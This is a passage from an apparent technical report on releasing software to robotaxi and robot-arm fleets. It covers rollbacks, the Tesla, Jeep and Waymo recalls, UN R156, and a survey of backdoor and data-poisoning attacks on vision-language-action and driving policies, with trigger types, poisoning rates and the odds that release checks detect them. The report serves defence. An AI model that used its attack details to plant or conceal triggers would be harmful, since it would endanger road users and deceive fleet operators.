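- If the machine has activated the update, it is already working with the new version, and cancelling has no effect.

Suppose the operator of the example fleet halts the 300-car stage after 180 cars have activated the candidate policy. The other 120 stay on the deployed policy, but the 180 keep driving a combined 27,000 miles a day on the candidate until the operator intervenes.

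A car in an underground garage may not receive the cancellation of an update and could activate it later. To prevent this, each machine should request permission from the server immediately before activation and stay on its current version if it gets no reply.

### Reverting, fixing, switching off or restricting

A team can revert a release without diagnosing the fault, so reverting is usually the best response when a fault arrived with the new release. It also carries little risk in the canary stage, since most of the fleet is still running the earlier version. But reverting removes the release's improvements along with its faults. For example, if Waymo returned its cars to a release from October 2025, the school bus fault would come back. Before each release, the team should therefore run the current regression suite on the version it would revert to.

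Engineers can make a quick fix only once they understand the fault. This works best for ordinary code, where they can often reproduce the fault, correct it and check that it has gone. A quick fix to the policy is riskier, because a policy retrained overnight is a new candidate and should go through the whole regression suite.

Switching off a function works when the fault is confined to that function and the machine is safe without it. A policy that is one large network may have no separate function to switch off. In that case, the operator can add a rule outside the policy, such as a lower speed limit, a ban on certain routes or, in a warehouse, a ban on arms picking up glass.

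Restricting where or when the fleet operates can work even if nobody knows the cause and no earlier version is better. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that encountered an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA (2026) recorded that all affected vehicles had this interim update by the same date, while the permanent remedy was still in development.

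Restricting where the fleet operates works only if the operator knows which conditions cause the fault, so it is a weak defence against a backdoor. If the trigger is a sign on one street, closing that street to the fleet stops the attack only until the attacker moves the sign. When nobody knows where a dangerous fault will appear and no earlier version is safe, the operator has to take the machines out of service.

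### What a machine needs before it can revert

To roll back, a machine needs the earlier version, either stored on board or downloaded again. A common design has two storage areas. The machine runs from one while it writes the update to the other, then switches over at a restart. Switching back takes minutes, but the next update overwrites the older version. If an operator releases weekly, the only earlier version on board would be last week's. Poisoned data may have entered training months earlier, so the operator should also keep at least one much older version that it trusts, on the machines or at the depot.

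The old policy must also work with the rest of the system. If the new release changed the map format, the old policy may not be able to read the maps. Changes to sensor calibration files or the link to remote staff can cause similar incompatibilities. The safest approach is to store the policy, maps and settings as one set and revert them together. The servers should support the previous format until the rollout is over. Engineers should also test the rollback on a few cars before each release, since an untested procedure may fail when the company needs it.

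A machine should not change its policy while it is moving. A robot arm holding something heavy has to put it down before switching. A robotaxi can finish its ride or pull over somewhere safe, then go to a depot, but it drives there on the suspect version. If 300 cars each drive five miles to a depot, the fleet covers another 1,500 miles on that version. For a severe fault, the operator may prefer to park the cars where they are and send staff to them.

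Some machines will be offline when a fix or rollback is sent. Tesla sent a fix to 11,704 customers' cars in October 2021, and 17 still lacked it four days later. An operator that owns its machines can find any that missed the update, and can set every machine to stop taking work after a fixed time without contact.

Protection against old software can also block a revert. An attacker may try to install a genuine old version because it has a known security hole. To prevent this, many devices store a counter that only goes up and refuse any software with a lower number. Unless the company has planned for it, they will also refuse a legitimate revert. Two common solutions are to raise the counter only after a release has proved reliable across the fleet, and to sign the old policy again under a higher number. The second lets the company leave the protection on, because the machine treats the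 old policy as a new update.

### The Tesla, Jeep and Waymo recalls

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes a fast response to a faulty software update. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released the update to customers with early access to its driver-assistance system. The update could interrupt communication between two chips in cars waking from a standby mode. The networks that process video then ran unevenly and could estimate the speed of other vehicles incorrectly, which led to false collision warnings and sudden braking.

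Customers began reporting the fault on Sunday morning. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, reverted the software to the nearest available version, or both. By that evening engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

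Tests on simulated driving scenes would probably have missed this fault, because a simulated drive normally starts with every computer awake. Tesla's limited release kept the fault from reaching most of its customers, although 11,704 cars is a large first stage. Switching off emergency braking left drivers without that safety function while Tesla worked on the fix.

The Jeep fault took longer to discover. FCA US, which makes Jeeps, sent an update to the unit that connects its Wrangler plug-in hybrids to the mobile network. The update could make the separate computer that controls the hybrid system reset while the car was moving, and the car could lose power without warning.

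According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the company opened its investigation on 14 October 2025. The same day, NHTSA called to report more than 200 complaints and mentions of the problem in online forums. FCA US later found 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault. The earliest dated from 10 October, the Friday before a US holiday weekend, which may partly explain why the investigation did not start sooner. The company had no warranty claims, so a team monitoring only those would have missed the fault. By 17 October it had stopped the loss of power by updating what it called the "backend policy", apparently a setting on its servers and not a trained model. It was still developing the permanent fix and knew of no accidents or injuries.

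On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. In a series of reviews beginning on 20 April, the company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

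The recall report published by NHTSA attributes the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better information about planned closures, which was part of the April response, would not have corrected either fault. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, the new software began to reach the cars on 16 June, and Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported that freeway service was back in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles by 30 July.

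| | Tesla, 2021 | Jeep, 2025 | Waymo freeways, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 11,704 | 24,238 | 3,871 |
| First known sign | Customer reports, 24 October | Customer, field or service records, 10 October | One event, 11 April |
| First response | Cancelled, reverted or switched off functions within hours | Opened an investigation on 14 October, with an interim fix by 17 October | Began reviews on 20 April that led to restrictions |
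| Corrected software | From 25 October | Still in development on 17 October | 16 to 29 June |

Waymo could not simply have rolled back to the previous version. The recall covers every fifth-generation Waymo system capable of driverless freeway driving, with production dates from March 2022, and the report does not link the fault to any one release. Restricting freeway driving let the company act the day after the May events and then take four weeks to prepare new software, while the cars could keep working on city streets.

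The gap between 11 and 20 April is harder to judge. One car entering a closed ramp might have been an isolated error, but five more on a single day made the pattern clear. A team that halted after every such event would react sooner but have more false alarms.

### What a delay costs

In the second canary stage of the example fleet, 300 cars each drive 150 miles a day. If the operator takes four days to act, the same time that passed between FCA US's earliest record and its investigation, the cars drive 300 × 150 × 4 = 180,000 miles on the bad version.

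| Time until the cars stop using the version | 300 cars | All 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 11,250 miles | 112,500 miles |
| 1 day | 45,000 miles | 450,000 miles |
| 4 days | 180,000 miles | 1.8 million miles |

If a fault causes a dangerous event once per 10,000 miles, 300 cars running the new version for four days would have about 18 events. Acting within six hours would cut that to about one. If the whole fleet were running the new version, it would have about 180 events in four days.

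Rolling back also takes time. If the cars can revert only at a depot and each visits once a day, they will wait 12 hours on average and drive another 22,500 miles in total. Calling them in early avoids most of that. If each of the 300 cars misses an hour of driving at 15 miles per hour, the fleet loses 4,500 miles, or 1% of a day's driving. A false alarm therefore loses little driving, although the team may also have to repeat part of the canary stage.

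### Why reverting does not cure poisoning

Reverting a release removes from the machines any engineering fault it introduced, and engineers can correct the code before the next release. Poisoned data, however, remain a danger after a revert.

Rolling back the model leaves the poisoned data in the training set. Adding clean recordings dilutes the poisoned episodes, but the next candidate still trains on all of them. The fleet may also add more, because software that selects unusual events is likely to pick out recordings of the attack. If the company trains on what the car did in those recordings, the model learns the bad behaviour again.

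The backdoor may also be older than the version the operator reverts to. Suppose the poisoned episodes entered training in March, in version 9 of a weekly release, and the attacker first used the trigger in June, when the fleet was running version 21. Reverting to version 20 would leave the backdoor in place. The attacker can wait to use the trigger until the robots no longer store the last clean version.

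Deleting the poisoned episodes may not remove the backdoor. Many teams start each retraining from the previous version's weights, so the new policy can inherit the backdoor from a version that learned it. Anything else the company made from the poisoned episodes, such as automatic labels, generated scenes or a simulator, can also pass it on.

### Recovering from a poisoned update

Reverting or restricting the fleet gives the operator time to find and remove the cause:

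1. Freeze data intake.
2. Find the first affected version.
3. Remove the source of the poisoned data.
4. Retrain from a version older than the first affected one.
5. Add the trigger to the regression suite.

The operator freezes intake by stopping retraining and sending new recordings to a separate store. The robots keep recording because investigators will want the footage. The team also copies the current training set as evidence before anyone changes it.

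A team that knows the trigger and has kept every release can easily find the first affected version by running each one through simulated scenes with and without the trigger. If the backdoor works in only 20% of triggered runs, 14 runs have about a 96% chance of showing it at least once. Testing 52 weekly versions would therefore take 728 triggered runs, which 100 machines could finish in under two hours at 13 minutes per run.

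An operator testing every version on a real arm at two minutes per attempt would need about 24 hours. Testing the middle version first and halving the range each time cuts this to six versions and under three hours, but it works only if the backdoor has stayed in every version since it first appeared. The team should also distrust the last version or two that seem clean, since a weak backdoor can go undetected in 14 runs by chance.

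The recall report for the school bus fault, which was an engineering fault, gives a comparable range. NHTSA lists the affected software as every version from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November. An operator can identify such a range for poisoned data only if it has recorded which data went into each version.

The team then looks at what entered the training set just before the first affected version. Checking the labels may not help, because in the billboard attack of Patel and colleagues every label was correct. It is better to trace the poisoned episodes to their source, such as a street, a week or a supplier, and remove everything from that source. Suppose a set of 10,000 episodes contains 100 poisoned ones, all from a few streets where the fleet recorded 600 episodes in total. Removing all 600 shrinks the set by 6% but also removes poisoned episodes that nobody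 recognised. If an insider or a stolen account added the data, the company also has to remove that access, or the attacker can add more.

Retraining should start from weights that predate the first affected version and use only the cleaned data. The new policy goes through every release check, and its rollout starts with the smallest canary group. Some poisoned data may have survived the cleaning, so the regression suite should include scenes with the trigger in many positions, sizes and lighting conditions, and matching scenes without it.

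In the meantime the fleet has to run something. The last clean version may be months old and lack fixes for faults the company has since corrected, so the operator may have to choose between a known engineering fault and a backdoor. Neither is safe without restrictions, but the operator can at least design restrictions around a fault it understands. If the team does not know the backdoor's trigger, it cannot run tests that depend on it and has to search the data or the policy itself for signs of tampering.

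### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 156, which applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and some farm machinery, is the main international rule on vehicle software updates. Warehouse arms and small delivery robots fall outside it. The EU and the UK use it, but the US does not. The UN (2021) defines software as digital data and instructions, which is broad enough to include the weights of a driving policy. Manufacturers need a certificate for their update process, valid for up to three years, and must:

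- identify every software version, and check before release that an update is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it;
- identify how the updated system depends on others, which was the weak point in the Jeep update;
- record that each update has passed verification and validation;
- protect updates against manipulation;
- make sure the vehicle has enough power to finish an update or recover from one, and can install it safely.

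The regulation requires that after "a failed or interrupted update" the vehicle can either restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This covers an update that did not install properly, but it does not clearly cover a policy that installs correctly and then drives badly, so a manufacturer could comply without being able to revert a corrupted update. The protection against manipulation has a similar gap. It is meant to stop someone altering the update file, but a policy trained on poisoned data is the file the company meant to send. The regulation requires protection against invalid updates but does not specifically mention blocking old software.

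Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the UN's *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). The proposal behind them, *UN R156* (2025) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), concerns software identification numbers, so the rollback requirement appears to be unchanged. The EU is still phasing the regulation in. In the UK, the regulation covers new complete vehicles whose makers update approved features after registration from 7 July 2026, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. The agency assesses companies by audit and interview, which tests whether a process exists more than how fast it works.

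ISO 24089 is a voluntary standard, which the agency names as the closest to the regulation. ISO published it in February 2023 and amended it in 2024. It covers the organisation, the servers, the vehicle and the running of an update campaign. It does not prescribe a particular technology or cover the development of the vehicle's functions, so a company could follow it closely and still have no protection against poisoned training data.

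In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems that requires a safety case, a safety management system, and continuous monitoring and reporting in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The UN received the draft on 28 July (UN, 2026), and countries have six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027.

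The US has no equivalent approval step for updates and relies on defect reporting. Under federal rules (49 CFR 573.6), a manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it exists. FCA US filed one day after its decision, Tesla three days after and Waymo four. The manufacturer must report even if it has already repaired nearly every vehicle over the air, as Tesla had.

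After that, the manufacturer has to send eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The five-day limit applies to reporting a defect, not to halting a rollout. Waymo restricted freeway driving 20 days before its Safety Board decided on the recall, and an operator should likewise act on its own stopping rules without waiting for a formal decision that a defect exists.

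## What experiments on backdoored robot policies show

Researchers have planted backdoors in their own robot policies to measure how well the backdoors work. Most of these experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions to move objects. Its four suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each, and the Long tasks have several stages.

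*TMT* (2026), a study of how to spot backdoors while a robot is working, illustrates three attacks on one LIBERO task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects. With GoBA, it picks up and carries off a "toxic box" instead. With DropVLA, it goes to the right object, but then the gripper opens.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sorts backdoor attacks by trigger type, but what the attacker has to control matters more to a release team.

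### Attackers who control the training

In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker runs the training, as an outside company might for a customer. They tested OpenVLA on all four LIBERO suites with three triggers: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The policy poisoned with the block averaged 96% success when the block was absent, against 97% for an unpoisoned policy, and failed every run when it was present. Policies poisoned with the mug or the stick completed at most 5% of triggered runs in any suite. Unpoisoned policies completed at least 93% of their tasks with a trigger in view, so the triggers alone did not cause the failures.

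For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy on data that included triggered recordings with random action labels. It completed none of its ordinary tasks, so any test would have exposed it. Later studies altered the data more carefully and did much better, so this result is a poor guide to what poisoned data can do.

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model with a changed training objective and then publishes it as an improved version. The triggers can be everyday objects, such as an upside-down cup or a potted plant in the background. When the trigger was an object in an unusual state, the better of the paper's two attacks on π0 left average success on runs without the trigger at 94%, the same as before the attack. The policy failed in 64% to 100% of triggered runs, depending on the suite. In the Goal suite, where the trigger was an upside-down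 cup, the policy failed in about 10% of runs when the cup was upright or on its side.

An operator that builds its policy on a downloaded model should take this attack seriously. The attack provides little evidence about the risk from manipulated field data, though, because someone who stages scenes for a fleet cannot change the training objective.

The same is true of the new attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, even though it poisons only 1% of the data. The attacker uses the victim's own model to design the trigger and also changes how the model learns from the poisoned recordings. On one suite, the full method made the arm complete the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered runs, compared with 20.4% when the trigger was an ordinary object.

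### Attackers who alter the training data

Other attackers can add or change demonstrations but cannot touch the model or training code. Kalra et al. (2025) found in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* that simple edits to the demonstrations were enough to plant a backdoor in policies that learn by copying them.

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack triggered by a physical object. Poisoned recordings teach the robot arm to pursue the attacker's goal when it sees the object, regardless of its instructions. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* re-ran GoBA on four models with 1% of the data poisoned. Depending on the model, the arm reached the attacker's goal in 8% to 17% of triggered runs but failed its instructed task in 73% to 94%. Unpoisoned versions of the same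 models failed the task in 6% to 32% of runs with the trigger in view.

At that poisoning rate, GoBA therefore makes a robot fail more reliably than it makes the robot do something specific. The arm nearly always went towards the trigger object, but with one model in the Spatial suite, about half of all runs then broke down between lifting the object and letting go of it. The attack also lowered the policies' clean success rates by 4 to 16 percentage points. In the same comparison, BackdoorVLA, the attack from *AttackVLA* that combines an object with a phrase in the instruction, reached its goal in 11% to 18% of runs. The researchers who ran the comparison were promoting a rival attack, and they also found that both older attacks reach their goals more often when more of the data is poisoned.

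In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) targeted a single action, opening the gripper. They added a red circle to the camera images in a few recordings and changed the gripper labels to match. The smallest dose was 0.31% of the 432 recordings in LIBERO's Spatial suite, which is one or two recordings. In 98.7% of triggered runs, OpenVLA then opened the gripper within 0.05 seconds of the circle appearing. Without the circle, it succeeded 99% as often as the unpoisoned policy.

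They also tried a trigger word in the instruction, which worked every time when 5% of recordings were poisoned. With 0.31% poisoned, attack success averaged 31% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 53 points. This fits a backdoor that worked in one run and hardly at all in the other two. The same poisoned data can therefore produce a backdoor in one retraining and not in the next, so a candidate policy without a backdoor does not prove that its training data are clean.

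*SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits the way many robot arms carry out a whole chunk of movements before using the camera again. An error of 1 millimetre per step adds up to 5 centimetres over a chunk of 50 steps. The attack adds a smooth drift as the gripper approaches an object, so the arm narrowly misses and appears to have failed in an ordinary way.

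The researchers poisoned one recording per task, or about 2% of the data. VLA-Adapter, a small vision-language-action model, then had a clean success rate of 95.3%, against 96.6% for the unpoisoned version, and an attack success rate of 93.2%. For π0 the clean rates were 92.4% and 93.2%, and attack success was 92.7%. Attack success here means the share of clean success that the trigger removes:

*ASR* = (*SR*<sub>clean</sub> − *SR*<sub>triggered</sub>) ÷ *SR*<sub>clean</sub>

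VLA-Adapter still completed about 6% of its triggered tasks. When the researchers poisoned only 1% of the data, some tasks had no poisoned recordings, and attack success fell sharply.

DropVLA and SilentDrift both edit the dataset files so that the video still shows the original demonstration but the recorded actions no longer match it. Demonstrating a task on a robot can't produce this mismatch, so the attacker needs write access to the dataset, as a supplier or an insider might have. GoBA doesn't require that access, because a dishonest demonstrator could record the arm picking up the trigger object while the instruction names a different task.

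The simulated attacks in DropVLA and SilentDrift also assume that the attacker can draw a mark on the camera image at a chosen moment, for example when the gripper comes within 15 centimetres of the object. In a real warehouse, the attacker would need access to the camera feed or a way to make a mark appear at the right time.

### Attackers who can reach the robot

The attacker in *State Backdoor* poisons the data and also sets the arm's starting position, which is the trigger. The researchers envision a maintenance technician who calibrates the arm. Such an attacker is plausible in a factory but very different from the stranger at the roadside.

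One study tested five models (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA) with a real low-cost arm on five tasks: placing a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. Each task had 100 recordings, ten of them poisoned. Averaged over the 25 combinations, the policies failed 93.6% of runs with the trigger present, ranging from 89.5% to 98.3%. Without the trigger, they succeeded in 89.1% of runs on average, compared with 90.6% for policies trained without poisoning.

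These are the strongest results on real hardware, but they have gaps. The comparison has no figure for unpoisoned policies that start from the altered position, and these might also fail more often because the pose is unfamiliar. The paper describes 100 trials per task, but a single set of 100 trials cannot produce a rate such as 98.3%, so the number of runs behind each figure is unclear.

The simulated results in the same paper are weaker. In the Long suite, the poisoned ACT policy completed only 48.3% of its clean runs, and its attack success rate was 45.7%. If that rate is simply the share of triggered runs that failed, the trigger did not make the policy fail more often, since 51.7% of the clean runs failed.

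*FlipVLA* (2026) describes an attacker who knows the model in full and flips selected bits in its weights so that the robot fails when a particular object is in view. The attack uses no poisoned data. The change can happen after a release review, so tests on the approved version would not reveal it. A robot that checks its model file against the approved copy should detect a change to the file, but not one made later in the computer's memory.

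### The results side by side

| Attack | Attacker controls | Policies and tests | Data poisoned | Clean success, unpoisoned → poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, block trigger | Training | OpenVLA, LIBERO | Attacker's choice | 97% → 96% | 98% (loss of success) |
| FlowHijack, object in an unusual state | Training | π0, LIBERO | Attacker's choice | 94% → 94% | 82% (task fails) |
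| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Training | Four models, LIBERO | 1% | 91% → 87% | 78% (attacker's task completed) |
| The same attack | Training | π0.5, real arm, four tasks | 1% | 62.5% → 60% | 57.5% (attacker's task completed), 90% (task fails) |
| GoBA, as re-run by *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | Data | Four models, LIBERO | 1% | 91% → 82% | 13% (attacker's task completed), 80% (task fails) |
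| DropVLA, red circle | Data | OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 0.31% | Falls by about 1% | 98.7% (gripper opens) |
| The same attack, blue cube | Data | π0-FAST, real arm, three tasks | 4% | Not reported | 20% |
| SilentDrift | Data | VLA-Adapter, LIBERO | About 2% | 96.6% → 95.3% | 93.2% (loss of success) |
| The same attack | Data | π0, LIBERO | About 2% | 93.2% → 92.4% | 92.7% (loss of success) |
| *State Backdoor* | Data and starting position | Five models, real arm, five tasks | 10% | 90.6% → 89.1% | 93.6% (task fails) |

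The figures in the last column measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. GoBA would look like one of the stronger attacks if the table counted only failed tasks. The unpoisoned LIBERO rates for GoBA and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* come from earlier publications, where the tests may have been run differently, so poisoning may not account for all of the drop in clean success.

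### Driving policies

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a pattern of movement by several other cars. The attacker poisons a driving policy's training data and later has cars move in that pattern near the victim's car, whose sensors detect it. This trigger is more practical on a road than a mark on a camera image, since anyone with a few cars can produce it.

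The study also found that the simple version of the attack often activated at the wrong time. A backdoor that also reacts to ordinary traffic is less useful to the attacker because it shows up as unexplained bad driving. The researchers therefore had to deal with these false activations, which would be harder for an attacker with less control over the training data.

*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model that a developer fine-tunes and uses in a driving system. The attacker adds a small share of poisoned video but cannot change the recorded driving actions or the software on the car. When the trigger is present, the world model predicts a clear road, so the planner that relies on it does not steer around the hazard. The attack assumes that the developer checks the quality of ordinary predictions and driving but does not test rare triggers exhaustively.

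BadDreamer leaves the labels correct, so it is closer to manipulated field data than attacks that rewrite actions are, but the attacker still has to get altered video into the training set. The billboard experiment by Patel and colleagues remains the closest match to the roadside attacker, although it targeted only a small classifier.

### From simulation to real robots

Attack success usually falls when researchers move from simulation to a real arm. DropVLA's success rate fell from about 99% to 20% over 200 trials, although a larger share of the recordings was poisoned for the real arm. The trigger in the real trials was a blue cube in the scene, and its position in the camera image changed whenever the arm moved. Position also mattered in simulation, where the trigger was a red circle. Moving the circle from the corner of the image to the centre cut attack success from 99.5% to 0.5% for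 a policy trained with only the visual trigger.

Backdoors planted by attackers who control the training seem less sensitive to the trigger's position. FlowHijack's trigger, an upside-down cup, worked at least 95% of the time in each of three places, and *BadVLA* also found that position made little difference. Even so, BadVLA succeeded in only 54% to 76% of triggered runs, depending on the model and task, when *State Backdoor* tested it on a real arm.

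The real-arm test in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* used 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each of four tasks. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials and failed its intended task in 72. With so few trials, the true success rate for the attacker's task could be from about 47% to 68%.

A backdoor with a low attack success rate on real hardware can still be dangerous if the attacker can try again. At 20% per attempt, an attacker who can show the cube ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent. Each failed attempt also looks like normal operation, so the attacker risks almost nothing by trying.

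Independent reproduction has given mixed results. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, rebuilt four of the attacks on SmolVLA, a small model, using two sets of recordings from a real arm:

| Attack | Data poisoned | Attack success, sorting cubes | Attack success, pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 20% | 86% | 74% |
| BadVLA | 20% | 38% | 82% |
| TabVLA (an early version of DropVLA) | 2% | 38% | 73% |
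| SilentDrift | 2% | 0% | 0% |

TabVLA also damaged the policy, which produced the attacker's action on 44% of untriggered images in the pick-and-place set. Syeda and Elmahallawy scored the policy's first predicted action on 100 recorded images and did not let the arm complete the tasks. This probably disadvantages SilentDrift, whose drift starts at zero and builds up over many steps. SilentDrift's complete failure still suggests that its published 93% depends on details of the model, the data or the test.

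### Retraining on clean data

Fleet operators retrain regularly, so it matters whether training on new clean recordings removes a backdoor. In the experiments, it weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. An and colleagues fine-tuned their compromised π0 on clean data for 10,000 steps. Attack success fell from 100% to 67.7% in the Goal suite and from 73.3% to 55.6% in the Spatial suite, while clean success stayed the same or rose slightly.

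*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports a similar pattern after 5,000 steps. Attack success fell from 86.4% to 73.4%, but clean success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the robot becoming less capable.

In both cases, the attackers controlled the training. A backdoor planted through a few poisoned recordings might fade faster, but an operator should not count on that if each update starts from the previous version's weights.

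### Small datasets that nobody had filtered

The datasets in these experiments are very small by fleet standards. DropVLA needed only one or two poisoned recordings in a set of 432, and it is unclear how many an attacker would need if a company trained on 10,000. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned data, the attacker would need about 31 recordings. If it depends on the number, one or two might still be enough, and adding clean data would protect the company much less than the percentages suggest. The experiments varied the poisoned share of small datasets, which does not distinguish between the two possibilities.

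SilentDrift weakened when some tasks had no poisoned example, which suggests that an attacker needs to poison each task separately. DropVLA's backdoor carried over to other tasks much better. A policy poisoned only on Spatial tasks opened its gripper in 96% of valid triggered runs on the Goal suite, which it had not been trained on. Dropping an object is the same movement in every task, whereas a near miss depends on where the object is.

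The experiments also put the poisoned recordings straight into training, without any filtering. A company's filters might remove an episode in which the arm drops a bottle or ignores its instruction, or favour it because it is unusual. The reported poisoning rates therefore describe the data that reached training, and an attacker may have to stage many more events, or fewer, to achieve them.

The tasks are narrow too. Most of the policies move a few objects around a table, and the robot has no other safety system. Protections outside the policy, such as a robotaxi's validation layer or an arm's force limits, could stop a backdoor that makes the robot hit something. They would do less against a backdoor that causes a near miss, as in SilentDrift, or directs the robot to the wrong object, as in GoBA, because each movement is acceptable on its own.

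### Attacks on commercial fleets

Researchers ran every attack in the table on models they had trained or downloaded themselves. These experiments show that robot policies can be backdoored, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a commercial fleet. None of the recalls described earlier is a documented case either. The companies traced the Tesla, Jeep, school bus and freeway faults to their own software.

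A real case could be hard to recognise. The robot would fail a few times near one object or on one street, and the failures might stop when the attacker removed the trigger. Engineers who recreated the scene without the trigger because they had not noticed it would see the policy behave normally and might close the report as a one-off. To avoid ruling out a backdoor too early, an operator can store the full sensor recording of every unexplained failure, including the seconds before it, and compare new cases with old ones.

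## Which release checks would notice a hidden trigger

A release check catches a backdoor only if the trigger is present while the candidate policy is running, the policy reacts to it, and somebody recognises the reaction as more than an ordinary mistake.

### The chance of detection

Let *p* be the probability that the trigger is present in a single run. Let *d* be the probability that, when it is present, the policy misbehaves and somebody notices. One run then reveals the backdoor with probability *pd* and misses it with probability 1 − *pd*. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of detection is:

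1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A run can be a simulated scenario, one attempt by a robot arm or one mile of driving. If a fraction *p* of runs contain the trigger and staff notice the attack in a fraction *d* of those, the team needs about 3/(*pd*) runs for a 95% chance of detection. For example, if the attack works in 80% of triggered runs and staff notice one success in four, *d* is 0.2.

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the same reasoning in a well-known estimate. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND used the binomial distribution, which gives the formula above. To show that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, an operator needs about 275 million miles without a death, which would take the example fleet 20 months. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, puts the requirement at hundreds of millions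 to hundreds of billions of miles and concludes that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

This kind of calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a quote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A fleet operator changes the system with every retraining, and an attacker who brings a trigger to the road changes how it is used.

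### Four kinds of corruption

A general loss of performance affects every run, so *p* is 1. Suppose a robot arm's success rate falls from 90% to 85%. If engineers could tell the extra failures from ordinary ones, *d* would be 0.05 and 59 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing one. They usually can't, because the deployed policy also fails 10% of the time, so they have to compare failure rates. That takes about 680 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

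A trigger that is common in ordinary scenes is easy to catch. Suppose a policy reacts badly to delivery vans with their hazard lights on, which a car passes once per 100 miles. If it misbehaves in 20% of those encounters and staff notice one misbehaviour in ten, *d* is 0.02. The 30 cars in the first canary stage drive 63,000 miles in 14 days and are almost certain to reveal the fault. If staff notice only one misbehaviour in 1,000, the chance of catching it is 12% after the first stage and 75% after both. An attacker has good reason to avoid such a trigger, because it would keep activating the backdoor before the fleet-wide release.

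The third kind is a trigger that occurs naturally but rarely, say once per 10 million miles. The two canary stages of the example fleet cover 693,000 miles, so they have a 6.7% chance of encountering it. If only 2% of encounters are noticed (*d* = 0.02), the chance of detection falls to about 0.14%. Shadow mode on the whole fleet would encounter the trigger after 22 days on average, and would need 67 days for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

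Waymo's freeway fault of 2026 behaved much like a hidden trigger, although nobody had planted it. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that, according to NHTSA, all the recalled cars had the fault, but the known cases fell on only three days in just over five weeks. At four million miles a week, the fleet drove about 21 million miles in that time, or about seven million miles for each day with a known case. The estimate is rough, partly because Waymo restricted freeway driving during the period. At that rate, 693,000 canary miles would have had about a 9% chance of including such a day.

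Rare faults are also hard to remove by testing and fixing. Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion test miles, its developers have seen each one about ten times and can fix them all. The second has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same testing reveals only 1% of them, and fixing those improves the car to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

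The fourth kind is a trigger that the attacker supplies at a time of their choosing. Before the full release, *p* can therefore be zero, and the formula then gives zero for any *n*, so adding canary cars or miles would not help.

### The regression suite

A regression suite contains the trigger only if an engineer happened to include it. In an example from *TMT*, a real robot arm is told to put a carrot in a pot. When there is an eggplant on the table, a policy poisoned with GoBA, the object-triggered attack, picks up a knife instead.

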